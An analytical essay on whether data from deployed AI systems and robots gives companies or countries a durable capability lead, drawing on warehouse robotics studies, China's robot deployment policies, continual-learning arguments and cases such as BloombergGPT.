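# Whether Data from Real-World Deployment Gives a Durable Lead in AI

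## How deployment produces data, and what a lasting lead would be

Deployment data are the records that an AI system or a machine produces while doing real work for users, including its failures and the corrections people make. Examples include the log of a chatbot conversation in which the user had to ask twice, and a warehouse camera's picture of a parcel slipping off a robot's suction cup. Developers can use such records to improve the system, which then attracts more use and produces more records. Much of the business press calls this feedback loop a "flywheel".

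In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright describe a feedback loop between use and improvement in products as different as Google Maps, TikTok and driverless cars. Companies learned from their customers through surveys and focus groups long before these products existed, but each round took months or years. With connected software, companies can change the product while people are using it.

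Analysts disagree about whether the loop produces a durable lead, meaning an advantage in capability that lasts for years against a rival who is trying to catch up. If a company stays ahead because nobody is chasing it, its lead is not evidence that its data protects it. Some analysts, many of them writing about China's factories and robots, expect whoever deploys the most machines to pull ahead and stay ahead. Others expect such leads to shrink, because extra data helps less and less, leaks to rivals, or has substitutes.

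### One warehouse robot, once round the loop

Amazon's warehouses use a robot arm called Robin, which ends in eight suction cups. It lifts parcels one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt and sets each on a small wheeled robot, which carries it to a drop point. Amazon researchers Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* that the fleet of Robin arms handles up to 5 million packages a day.

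The robot policy is the part that can improve with data. It is the trained model that turns what a robot senses, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements. Robin had a modest version in 2023, in which a trained model scored the possible grips and conventional software planned the arm's path. Newer systems called vision-language-action models go from camera images and an instruction straight to movements. Engineers often train them to imitate human demonstrations, which data from real work can supplement. As the robotics company Physical Intelligence explains, a robot trained this way makes small mistakes, and each mistake leaves the scene slightly different from those in the demonstrations. Deployed robots encounter such scenes all the time.

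Each time Robin attempts a pick, its sensors log a colour image from a camera above the belt, depth images, the station, the type of arm and gripper, and whether the pick worked. The log can miss the cause of a failure, because it holds only what the sensors detect. Li and colleagues found that a sizeable share of failed picks came from causes outside the model's inputs, such as worn suction cups. More records of the same kind would not have helped. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) traced a large proportion of failures in a packaging trial to cameras with a poor view of the objects. The number of installed robots is also a poor measure of deployment data, because many of them have little to log. A review of robot capabilities by the research group Epoch AI found that most industrial robots in use still follow scripts, like an arm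 that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

Next, a person or a machine has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. This is easy for Robin, since a vision system can check whether the parcel reached the wheeled robot. It is harder for another Amazon robot, which pushes items into crowded fabric shelves. *Stow* (2025) reports that people labelled all 100,000 attempts in the study as successes, harmless failures, dropped items or damage. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that feedback loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. It says early projects concentrated on grasping for this reason, since a robot can detect without human help whether it is holding something. Even a recent system that pools the experience of 96 robots, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), relies on people to mark each attempt as a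 success or failure and to reset the scene afterwards. Labels can also be late, wrong or missing. For example, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) notes that when a monitor halts an attempt that looks likely to fail, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

What a robot gets better at depends on which outcomes are labelled in its training data. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) compared an improved picking method for Robin with the old one, over a million picks each, in work cells that resemble the real ones. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, but accidental pickups of several parcels at once rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%. The underlying model had learned only from labels for missed picks, and the researchers suspect that a firmer grip lifts more parcels at once.

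Most records add little to training, because Robin usually succeeds and a random sample of its picks would contain few failures. For the 2023 model, the researchers assembled about 395,000 picks, less than a tenth of what the fleet could handle on one busy day, and deliberately raised the share of failures to about 15%. They then swapped some 41,000 of these picks, most near the middle of a parcel, for picks at more varied positions. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random successful pick above a random failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On test picks from all over the parcel, the swap raised this from 0.802 to 0.848. A model trained on an older, smaller set had scored 0.807 on the same test, so the newer, larger set did no better there until the researchers made its picks more varied.

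A company may also lack the right to use the records. Under Article 4(13) of the EU's Data Act, the company that holds a connected machine's non-personal data may use it only under a contract with the machine's user, though the act exempts many small manufacturers from this rule. If a warehouse operator strikes the clause permitting this use from its contract, the company can't train on that data, however many robots the warehouse runs.

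Then comes retraining. Robin's 2023 model was a collection of decision trees, quick to train and to run. Large policies are another matter. A rule of thumb from language models, which *Physical AI* sets out, puts training computation at about six operations per model parameter per unit of data:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × data

Training a model of the same size on twice the data takes about twice the computation, so a company with a huge fleet and too few chips will leave much of its data unused. Retraining can also do harm. A model may lose old skills as it gains new ones, and if a loose camera mount is causing failures, training on those failures teaches the policy to compensate for the loose mount when someone should tighten it instead.

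Finally, the developer sends the new version to the fleet. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-handling robots, has typically sent out updated models about once a month. *Physical AI* recommends starting with a few supervised robots while others keep running the old version for comparison, and being ready to switch back if the new version performs poorly. Average performance across a fleet can improve while robots with one type of gripper get worse. A customer whose line already works may reasonably refuse the update. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, quotes the head of the warehouse-robot maker Nomagic calling 99.9% reliability "the cost of being allowed in the building". Robots that stay on the old version gain nothing from the retraining and provide no data on how the new version fails.

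The loop improved Robin's picking. In a fleet-wide trial with about 1.16 million picks for each method, choosing grips with the trained model instead of hand-written rules cut failures from 7.7% to 6.3%. Nomagic aimed its new model at the situations where its robots most often got stuck, and says that robot-caused calls for human help roughly halved. Both gains took human work. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, argues that fully automatic loops are very rare and that most need staff to gather, clean and secure the data for as long as the loop runs.

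### Who learns from whom

Across-user learning uses pooled data from all users to improve a product for every user. For example, the record of a parcel slipping in one warehouse might be used to improve robots in every warehouse. Within-user learning uses one user's past use to improve the product for that user alone. A smart thermostat does this when it learns what times its owner likes the bedroom cool, which is not useful to anyone else.

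Hagiu and Wright argue that within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, since a rival's thermostat would have to start learning again, but doesn't help the company win new ones. Across-user learning does help win new customers, and a company is in the strongest position when it has both. Hagiu notes that a chatbot customised for one company gets better the more the company's employees use it, but none of what it learns passes to the general model. A provider could therefore have millions of business users on those terms and gain little across-user learning from them.

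Across-user learning differs from an ordinary network effect, in which users gain from each other directly. A telephone becomes more useful as more people have one, without an engineer having to retrain anything. Hagiu's example is Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, which took in about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees. Buyers go there because sellers do, and a seller who moves alone to a better site finds no buyers. With a data loop, a customer can usually switch to a rival search engine or robot supplier without anyone else switching, provided the rival's product is good. The rival may also be able to buy data or write a better algorithm, which is easier than acquiring a crowd of users. But a data loop is more durable in one respect, because the records of customers who have left can go on improving the product, whereas a marketplace loses most of its value when its sellers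 leave.

Learning by doing, an older idea that doesn't depend on AI, is the fall in cost or defects that comes as a producer gains experience. For example, workers find a quicker order for the steps, engineers adjust a tool that keeps jamming, and suppliers learn which tolerances matter. Economists often summarise the effect as a fixed percentage drop in unit cost for each doubling of total output to date. The knowledge ends up in people, procedures and equipment, and much of it is never recorded in a form that could train a model. A factory can therefore learn a great deal by doing while producing almost no usable deployment data. Collecting terabytes of sensor readings also doesn't guarantee that it will get better at making anything.

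### What kind of lead

Claims that somebody is "ahead" in deployment often conflate having more data, having a more capable system and having lower costs. More data need not mean more capability. Smart thermostats reach most of their value after a modest amount of use, and Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why Nest, which made the first one, now faces serious competition. They add that an entrant with a better algorithm can beat an incumbent with more data. More capability also need not mean lower cost. *Physical AI* proposes measuring cost as total spending on equipment, operation, human help, maintenance and spoiled material, divided by the number of valid outputs. A robot that succeeds more often can do worse on that measure if each human rescue takes longer. Cheap labour or cheap motors can also give a country the lowest cost per parcel even if its robots' control policy is mediocre.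 Here, a durable lead means a lead in capability, so figures for data or cost are evidence of one only when an argument connects them to capability.

A lead in capability can be measured in performance or in time. A performance gap is the difference in scores on the same day, and its apparent size depends heavily on what is scored. In an illustrative calculation from *Physical AI*, a robot that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a job of fifty independent steps in 36% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the job in 61% of attempts, so a lead of one percentage point per step becomes a lead of about 25 points in completed jobs. A time gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It can't be inferred from the performance gap alone, because a large difference in scores may close in months where progress is fast, while a small one near the maximum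 score may take years.

The last few percentage points of accuracy can be what customers pay for. Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that simulation and human demonstrations can bring a model to about 80% accuracy on a fairly wide range of tasks. Wulfmeier says that is basically useless in a working warehouse, because a robot is often uneconomical if it needs a person's help even once an hour.

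It can be hard to tell which country or company holds a lead built on deployment data. Nomagic has its European headquarters in Warsaw and its American one in Georgia. It trains on picks from its customers' warehouses, including two million a month for the fashion platform Zalando, and it first deployed its new model at a Swiss online retailer. If those records put Nomagic ahead, it is hard to say which country is ahead. The company that deploys the robots may also share the lead with its supplier. The American company Ultra runs packing robots in its customers' warehouses on models from Physical Intelligence. When a robot has trouble, a person steps in, and the intervention yields data for the next model. According to Physical Intelligence (2026), the robots packed more items per hour once Ultra's data went into the model's initial training. At least part of the resulting lead therefore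 belongs to Physical Intelligence.

A region can also keep a lead over the rest of the world even if no single firm in it keeps one for long. This might happen where engineers change employers often and the same suppliers serve every robot maker. Forecasts about China usually concern a national lead of this kind, so one company's success or failure in keeping its advantage neither confirms nor refutes them.

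### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that the loop exists and improves products. They disagree about how fast the returns to data fall, meaning how much performance still improves when the amount of data grows by a given factor. If most systems are like thermostats, a follower needs only a modest fleet to catch up. But the largest fleet may keep benefiting from its extra miles if most systems are like driver assistance, where Hagiu and Wright locate much of the economic value in improving accuracy from 90% towards 99.99%. The two sides also disagree about how much of the data is usable, since some is lost, unlabelled or legally unavailable for training.

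Whether deployment data gives a lasting lead also depends on whether other data can replace it. Wulfmeier, who worked extensively on simulation at Google DeepMind, doubts that simulated practice or recordings of people steering robots by remote control can economically close the remaining gap to the reliability warehouses need. Many robot developers are betting that one or both will. In other industries, substitutes have been plentiful. A Tokyo start-up trained its shoplifting detector on 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video, and Hagiu and Wright point out that many other start-ups could get similar footage.

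They also disagree about whether rivals learn from the data. A rival can copy a design feature visible in the finished product without having the data behind it. An improvement hidden in a complicated process, such as which call-centre employee should take which call, is much harder to copy. A robot policy could turn out to resemble either kind of improvement.

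## The case that deployment data compounds into a lasting lead

Ngor Luong, a policy analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Two Loops* (2026). *Two Loops* describes one feedback loop that runs through software and another that runs through factories. Luong thinks they reinforce each other and could give China a durable advantage even if American companies keep building the most capable models.

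### Two loops, joined by small models

The digital loop starts with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Most Chinese labs release their models this way. Other developers adapt them for their own purposes and often upload the results for others to build on. By the end of 2025, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, held more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of these, a small video-captioning model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, was the most downloaded model on the site late that year. Labs also refine one another's models, which spares them the cost of training from scratch.

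Alibaba gets mostly other people's models from this loop, and few records of use, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send anyone its logs. American companies can use the same models. Luong reports that Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, and repeats one investor's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Models that are open to everyone can't hold a rival back for long, so the case for a durable lead rests mainly on the factories.

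The physical loop is the usual feedback loop run on production lines, except that a better model can also take on harder jobs, which yield richer records. Luong holds that no amount of scraped web text or synthetic data can replicate what factories produce this way. The main example is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras feed an AI inspection system, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. But the example doesn't show that the records led to a better model or that any other factory gained from them, and the argument depends on at least one of these being true.

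Small, specialised models connect the digital and physical loops. An inspection camera needs only a modest vision model tuned on pictures from its production line, and the model can run on a computer in the factory. The digital loop supplies the starting model for free, and the physical loop supplies the workplace and the records. Luong cites researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, who argue that small models can handle most of the routine work in AI agent systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest models. Because each round of tuning takes little computing power, Luong thinks American controls on advanced chips have little effect on this loop.

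Progress in one Chinese industry can also speed up progress in related ones. *Embodied AI* (2026), by the German China-research institute MERICS, gives the example of the carmaker XPeng, whose humanoid robot navigates with algorithms developed for self-driving. Government policy gives companies a further reason to keep data they might otherwise delete, such as old sensor logs. The Communist Party's leadership named data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and the finance ministry has since issued rules that let companies record qualifying data as an asset on their balance sheets.

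Luong includes some facts that complicate the argument. China's data security law restricts the sharing of personal data, and a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". American models also received 93% of global visits to leading language models' websites in August 2025, according to the research organisation RAND. If use makes a system better, Chinese chatbot developers should be as worried about that share as American officials are about Chinese factories.

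### The state as first customer

A robot maker needs deployments to collect data, and needs data to build a robot that customers want to deploy. Sunny Cheung (2026) argues in *The Deployment Gap*, published by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, that China is breaking this deadlock by having state-owned companies buy early. Cheung adds that better robots also make the next customer's decision less risky. American start-ups, he argues, are often stuck with small pilots that bring in too little data and too few orders.

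State purchases of humanoid robots and related systems rose from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024, according to a Reuters review that Cheung cites. A single buyer can matter a great deal at this stage. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state-affiliated phone company China Mobile bought $17 million of humanoids in 2025 from several makers, including Unitree, in which China Mobile is also an investor.

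In June 2026 the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies turned this approach into a national programme. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026) summarises the rules. Ten provinces and cities must each pick at least 20 workplaces for robots to train in, and each participating state-owned company must pick at least ten. At each workplace the user and the robot maker form a consortium with model developers, parts suppliers and researchers. The user opens the site and supplies data about how the work is done, and the partners agree in advance who will own the results. Under what Cheung calls "validate one, deploy many", the local government or parent company is then supposed to install the winning system at similar sites after tests of success rate, safety and cost.

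English accounts differ on the target. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) puts it at 10,000 robots deployed by the end of the year, while Cheung writes of tens of thousands. The Chinese notice, carried by the ministry's news account 工信微报 in *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), is looser. It calls for the *capacity* to deploy robots on the scale of ten thousand, along with more than 100 high-value uses, so the ministries could declare success with far fewer than 10,000 robots at work. The ministries also ask the consortia to build datasets that record whole-body movements, the forces a robot applies and how it handles abnormal situations, and encourage them to share their models through national open-source communities. Such sharing would help build a national lead, but it might put the company that shares at a disadvantage.

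Beijing Municipal Government's planning form for the programme, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, includes a worked example. Ten humanoids are to take over from workers who plug and unplug test connectors carrying several hundred volts at the end of a battery production line. The robots must place each plug to within half a millimetre, in no more than 15 seconds, with a success rate of at least 99%. At that pace, a robot working without a break would make 240 attempts an hour and could fail two or three times while still meeting the standard. Nomagic's Wulfmeier considers even one call for help an hour often too many, so by his measure such a robot could still be a poor buy unless it can recover from most failures by itself. The form also has boxes for plans to copy the system within the same company, across the industry or into other sectors.

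Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at a Chinese government research academy, expects China's real-world training programme for humanoid robots to bring orders for robots and parts in the short term. He expects the accumulated data to produce better models only in the medium term. His forecast appears in *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026), an article in China's *Economic Information Daily* (经济参考报).

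### Chan's broader race

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution often appears on the same side of the debate but makes a different claim. In testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan (2026) described several AI races running at once. He said Chinese companies and officials put more weight on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical products than on reaching human-level AI first. He expects the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains to win.

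A country could win on those terms without having the most capable systems, so Chan's forecast could come true without any durable lead in capability. Chan also told the committee that American models were ahead by several months or more, and that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. A bigger problem for the deployment argument is that Chan names American organisations as leaders in two physical fields: Waymo and Tesla in self-driving, and Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind in the general-purpose models that control robots. Chan worries that they may struggle to manufacture at scale because China has the deeper supply chain for robot parts, but that concern is about hardware and would hold even if deployment data were worthless.

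### How large China's deployment is

The best counts of factory robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts worldwide installations in 2025 at just over 600,000, 59% of them in China.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
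| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China thus installed about nine robots for every one in the United States. Its factories had 2,027,000 in operation at the end of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts that stock at roughly four and a half times Japan's, the second largest.

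Cheung and Nathanael Cheng, in The Wire China, overstate the case when they infer from such numbers that "every robot installed becomes a sensor platform and training instrument." As MERICS points out, most robots in Chinese factories are fixed, single-purpose machines, which have little to log. Foreign suppliers also provided 45% of the robots installed in China in 2025, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that their installations grew by 27%, compared with 15% for domestic suppliers. Depending on the contracts, some of the records from Chinese factories may improve Japanese or European robots.

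Humanoids fit the argument better, since their makers want them to learn many tasks, but the counts are much less reliable. MERICS puts Chinese production in 2025 at 12,800, about 90% of the world total. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) puts annual shipments at 14,400, or eight in ten worldwide. The *Economic Information Daily* article, 经济参考报, reports that Chinese makers shipped about 17,000 in 2025, which is more than the 16,000 that Grant-Chapman and colleagues estimate for the whole world. The sources disagree more about 2026. For the first half of the year, Xinhua reports about 19,100 shipments worldwide, while Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) reports more than 40,000 for China alone. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a humanoid. Grant-Chapman and colleagues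 also warn that start-ups have reasons to inflate their sales, and buyers to exaggerate their purchases to collect subsidies. Unitree's own count of more than 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025, which Cheung takes from the company's stock-market filing, is firmer.

All these sources agree that China makes the great majority of humanoids, but they don't show how many of them do useful work. MERICS finds that many go to research labs and training centres, where they may generate plenty of data but no deployment data, because nobody is relying on the work. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, has said that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. Even so, Grant-Chapman and colleagues judge that Chinese companies have "a decisive lead in amassing data through real-world deployment" and that this lead will widen as production grows. They give no measure of the data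 itself and base their judgement on the number of machines.

### Software that learns on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel popularized a parallel argument about software in an essay on continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training has ended. Patel (2025) complains that language models lack this ability. A model may pick up an editor's taste during a session, but the next session starts from scratch, or at best from written notes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt and then leave notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument.

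Patel expects the value of AI to jump suddenly once developers solve the problem of getting models to learn on the job. Copies of a model would work in thousands of jobs and, unlike human employees, could merge what they learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and in 2025 gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

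In a follow-up, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel reasons that the best model would attract the most work and the hardest work, and that feedback from this work would improve it further. Labs would therefore lose experience by delaying a release. For example, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, a loss of four months of experience under continual learning. Customers would also find it harder to switch providers, because they would lose a model that had spent months learning about their company. Patel expects labs to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

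This combines within-user and across-user learning, and the across-user part is less certain. Patel concedes that merging what many separately updated copies have learned into one model may be harder than updating a single customer's copy, but he expects labs to manage it "in due time". If they don't, the leader will keep its existing customers but won't have much more to offer new ones. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's first essay, wrote that models learned less well on the job than people did because they were worse at judging whether their own work had succeeded and learned less from each attempt. The difficulty of judging success in office work is the same labelling problem that Amazon's stowing robot has.

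Patel has also conceded that the benefits of wider deployment probably diminish. In an example about AI consultants, Patel supposes that the first thousand copies would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. The gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. To take an invented case, suppose that

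error rate ∝ (number of copies)^−0.1

Doubling the number of copies would then cut errors by about 7%, and a tenfold increase would cut them by about 21%. A lab with twice as many customers as its rival would have an advantage, but a better training method could easily erase it.

### The argument in five premises

The argument has the same structure for robots and for software. The lead is durable only if all of the following are at least roughly true.

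1. *The relevant data are scarce.* Language models learned from text that people had already put online. Grant-Chapman and colleagues point out that no comparable store of robot movements exists, and MERICS adds that differences between robots make the existing datasets hard to share. Few people dispute that such data are scarce now. Robot experiments test how far video of people and purpose-made recordings can relieve the shortage.

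2. *Use produces data that the developer can train on.* Evidence from factories bears on this most directly, because factories are where China's advantage in numbers is greatest.

3. *More data keeps making the system better.* None of these writers measures the returns to data, and Patel expects them to fall. Robot experiments can measure them, and so can studies of search engines and AI assistants. Driverless cars offer a further test, since companies with very different mileages have tried to build the same thing.

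4. *Rivals can't get the data, or its lessons, some other way.* Luong asserts this about factory data. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, and Khurram Javed make a more general case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, and they have founded a company on that belief. Experiments that train robots on simulation or human video test whether substitutes work. The history of manufacturing tests whether know-how stays with the producer who gained it.

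5. *Better systems win more use.* Economic models examine when this holds and when a follower can break the cycle, for example by cutting its price. Chinese policy can stand in for it for a while, because a province with a quota of 20 workplaces will find room for robots whether or not they are the best available. Once the quotas and subsidies end, the robots will have to win customers on performance and price.

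## The case that data leads wear away

A durable lead requires all five premises to hold, so sceptics need to refute only one. Their evidence comes mostly from software, where companies have claimed for years that their data protects them from competitors, and some of those claims have since proved wrong.

### When customer data protects a company

Hagiu and Wright made the argument for managers in "When Data Creates Competitive Advantage", an early 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article, and restated it in *Is knowledge power?* a year later. They set seven tests of how well data protects a company. Data protects better if it adds a lot of value for customers, keeps adding value as use grows, and stays relevant for a long time. It also helps if rivals have less to gain from future data, can't easily copy the improvements, and can't find a substitute for the data. The last test is whether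 data from one user improves the product for others.

Data from use can give a company a lead only if it improves something people choose the product for. A smart TV can log everything its owner watches, but people choose a TV for its picture and screen size, so better viewing data wins its maker few sales. TikTok meets this condition because its recommendations are a large part of why people use it.

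A data lead is worth less when the benefit of extra data levels off sooner, even if the total benefit is the same. Suppose the leader's data adds 100 points of value to a product, and a follower has a tenth as much data. The follower gets 10 points if value rises in proportion to data, but 79 if value rises with the 0.1 power of data. In the second case, the follower might make up the difference with a modest discount.

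A follower may also have more left to learn. With a better algorithm, it gains more from each new customer than the leader does, so it can afford to charge less, or nothing, to attract them. Hagiu and Wright use a formal model to work out when this is enough to overtake the leader.

In speech recognition, a data advantage disappeared. Users of Dragon, once the most popular dictation program, had to train it on their own voices, and it became more accurate the longer the same person used it. Researchers then built systems that learned from existing databases and could transcribe a new speaker with little or no training on that person's voice. Many companies now sell transcription based on such systems.

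A company can also have a lot of data of the wrong kind. Hagiu and Wright cite x.ai, a start-up whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Google had Gmail and Google Calendar, but x.ai's founder said that Google had no useful data, because none of its records showed a person negotiating with an AI agent. The logs of two million scripted factory robots might be equally useless for training a humanoid. But the x.ai example also supports the view that data leads last, since a company could get records like x.ai's only by deploying an agent.

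### Rising costs and falling value

Casado and Lauten (2019), in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, go further and argue that data often behaves in the opposite way to ordinary economies of scale. A factory spreads its fixed costs over more units as it grows. A company collecting data can get its first records cheaply by scraping the web, offering early users something in exchange, borrowing data from another field or generating artificial examples. After that, records that add anything new are harder to find, slower to label and useful to fewer customers. Old records also go stale as streets and attitudes change, so a company with more records has more to keep up to date.

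The main evidence for this view comes from Arun Chaganty of the start-up Eloquent Labs, who studied a customer-support chatbot. Many customers asked simple questions, such as where their package was, but most questions were messier, and many came up only once. Coverage of customers' questions levelled off at about 40%, after which more transcripts brought no advantage. That ceiling partly reflects the technology of 2019. A current language model can understand an oddly worded question about a missing parcel without having seen the shop's transcripts, so a rival's collection of transcripts is worth even less.

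Casado and Lauten are investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which profits when start-ups beat established companies and so has a reason to play down the value of those companies' data. But they had also written at length about data network effects, and their article warns start-ups against relying on their own data. The bigger weakness is their evidence, which is little more than one chart and their impressions of companies they have seen. One of these companies, which they don't name, used synthetic data to beat two huge incumbents with decades of records.

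### How general models overtook BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data company, is a better-documented case. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance. They assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text (a token is a word or part of one), perhaps the largest specialised collection at the time, and added 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat three general models on four of five public finance tasks. It did better still on Bloomberg's own tests of whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, averaging 62 points against 36 for the next-best model.

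Within months, general models had outscored it on most of the public tasks. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training in finance.

| Task (score out of 100) | Best of the three earlier general models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
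| Answering questions about earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 76 |
| Judging sentiment towards a named company or topic | 53 | 75 | 88 |
| Judging sentiment in financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 |

The comparison has limits as a test of data against algorithms. Li, Chan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better partly because it was larger, and its training data may have included some of the public test questions. They also couldn't run it on Bloomberg's internal tests, where the company's model had its biggest advantage. Some narrow datasets were still valuable. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored 95 on the gold headlines after training on labelled examples of the same task.

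BloombergGPT is also a weaker test of private data than its name suggests. About four-fifths of its financial text came from web pages, which others could have collected. Bloomberg's own writing made up only 0.7% of the training set, and almost none of the training set was deployment data.

More tellingly, Bloomberg's head of terminal products told A-Team Insight in April 2026 that BloombergGPT was a research model "not used at all in any of our products" (*Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*). The company now combines commercial models, open-weight models and small models of its own. Its data is still valuable because clients pay to search it. For example, its card-transaction records help them estimate a company's sales before the company reports them. A firm can therefore keep a strong data business without leading in AI capability.

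Smaller specialised models have had similar trouble. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested two finance-tuned models on finding errors in financial documents, and both did substantially worse than Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. In education, *ELBench* (2026) found that general models matched or passed two specialised ones within months of their release, through ordinary updates.

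According to *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, so extra training on texts about armed conflict added much that it lacked. Its successor, ModernBERT, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which already included a great deal about conflict. On this account, general models catch up because the public web already contains much of what the specialists collected.

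Private data can still help a developer who uses it early enough. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models given specialised text only at the end of training with models that also had a small share of it mixed in from the start. Mixing it in early worked better than adding more general text or more parameters. But early mixing requires access to the first and most expensive stage of training, which most owners of specialised data don't have.

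### Whether compute and better methods decide

Many sceptics think that computing power and methods matter more than the quantity of data, whereas the investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2018 that data quantity becomes decisive once a country has enough computing power and engineering talent, and that this favoured China. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, judged the benefit that chatbot makers got from users' conversations "relatively minor" next to the economies of scale in training. A developer with plenty of chips can also make up for some missing data with techniques such as simulation, which use a lot of computing power, though this may give a durable lead to whoever owns the most chips.

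In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how far extra computing power can make up for a shortage of text. Developers who run short of text usually repeat it and enlarge the model, but eventually the model memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Kim and colleagues discouraged memorising with a penalty on large parameter values up to 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited computing power, these changes would match the usual method's results using about a fifth of the data. In a test on mathematical text, training on 4 billion tokens with these changes gave better results than training on 73 billion in the usual way. Most of the experiments were tiny, starting from 200 million tokens, and the methods may not reduce the need for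 robot data as much.

Data still matters. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on Dwarkesh Patel's website, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. But most of the datasets were selected from the same public crawl of the web. The gains came from choosing and cleaning text well, much as Amazon's researchers improved Robin by choosing more varied picks. A rival can learn to do that without a private collection.

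### Why better methods might help the leader

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) separates two effects of methods that learn more from the same data. The "access effect" is that more developers can reach any given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that every developer, including the one with the most data, gets better results from the data it already has.

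They treat performance as a function f of the amount of data d, which always rises but eventually flattens. Two of the ways in which a better method could change it are

f(d) → f(d + c)  or  f(d) → f(a × d)

Some advances are like giving every developer the same extra batch of data, *c*, which might happen if simulated practice became good enough to use. Others make each record *a* times as useful, for example because developers choose more informative ones. Suppose the leader has 100 units of data and the follower has 10. If each gains 90 units, the leader goes from having 10 times as much data as the follower to having 1.9 times as much. If every record becomes ten times as useful instead, the leader's advantage stays at 10 times. A good simulator that everyone can use may therefore threaten a data lead much more than a better learning algorithm does.

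Even when an improvement brings scores closer together, the leader may gain more from it. Tucker and colleagues calculate the average number of successes before a failure as p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. If a follower's robot succeeds 90% of the time and a leader's succeeds 99% of the time, they average 9 and 99 successful jobs before a failure. If a new method then cuts both error rates to a tenth, the gap in success rates shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.9, but the averages rise to 99 and 999 jobs.

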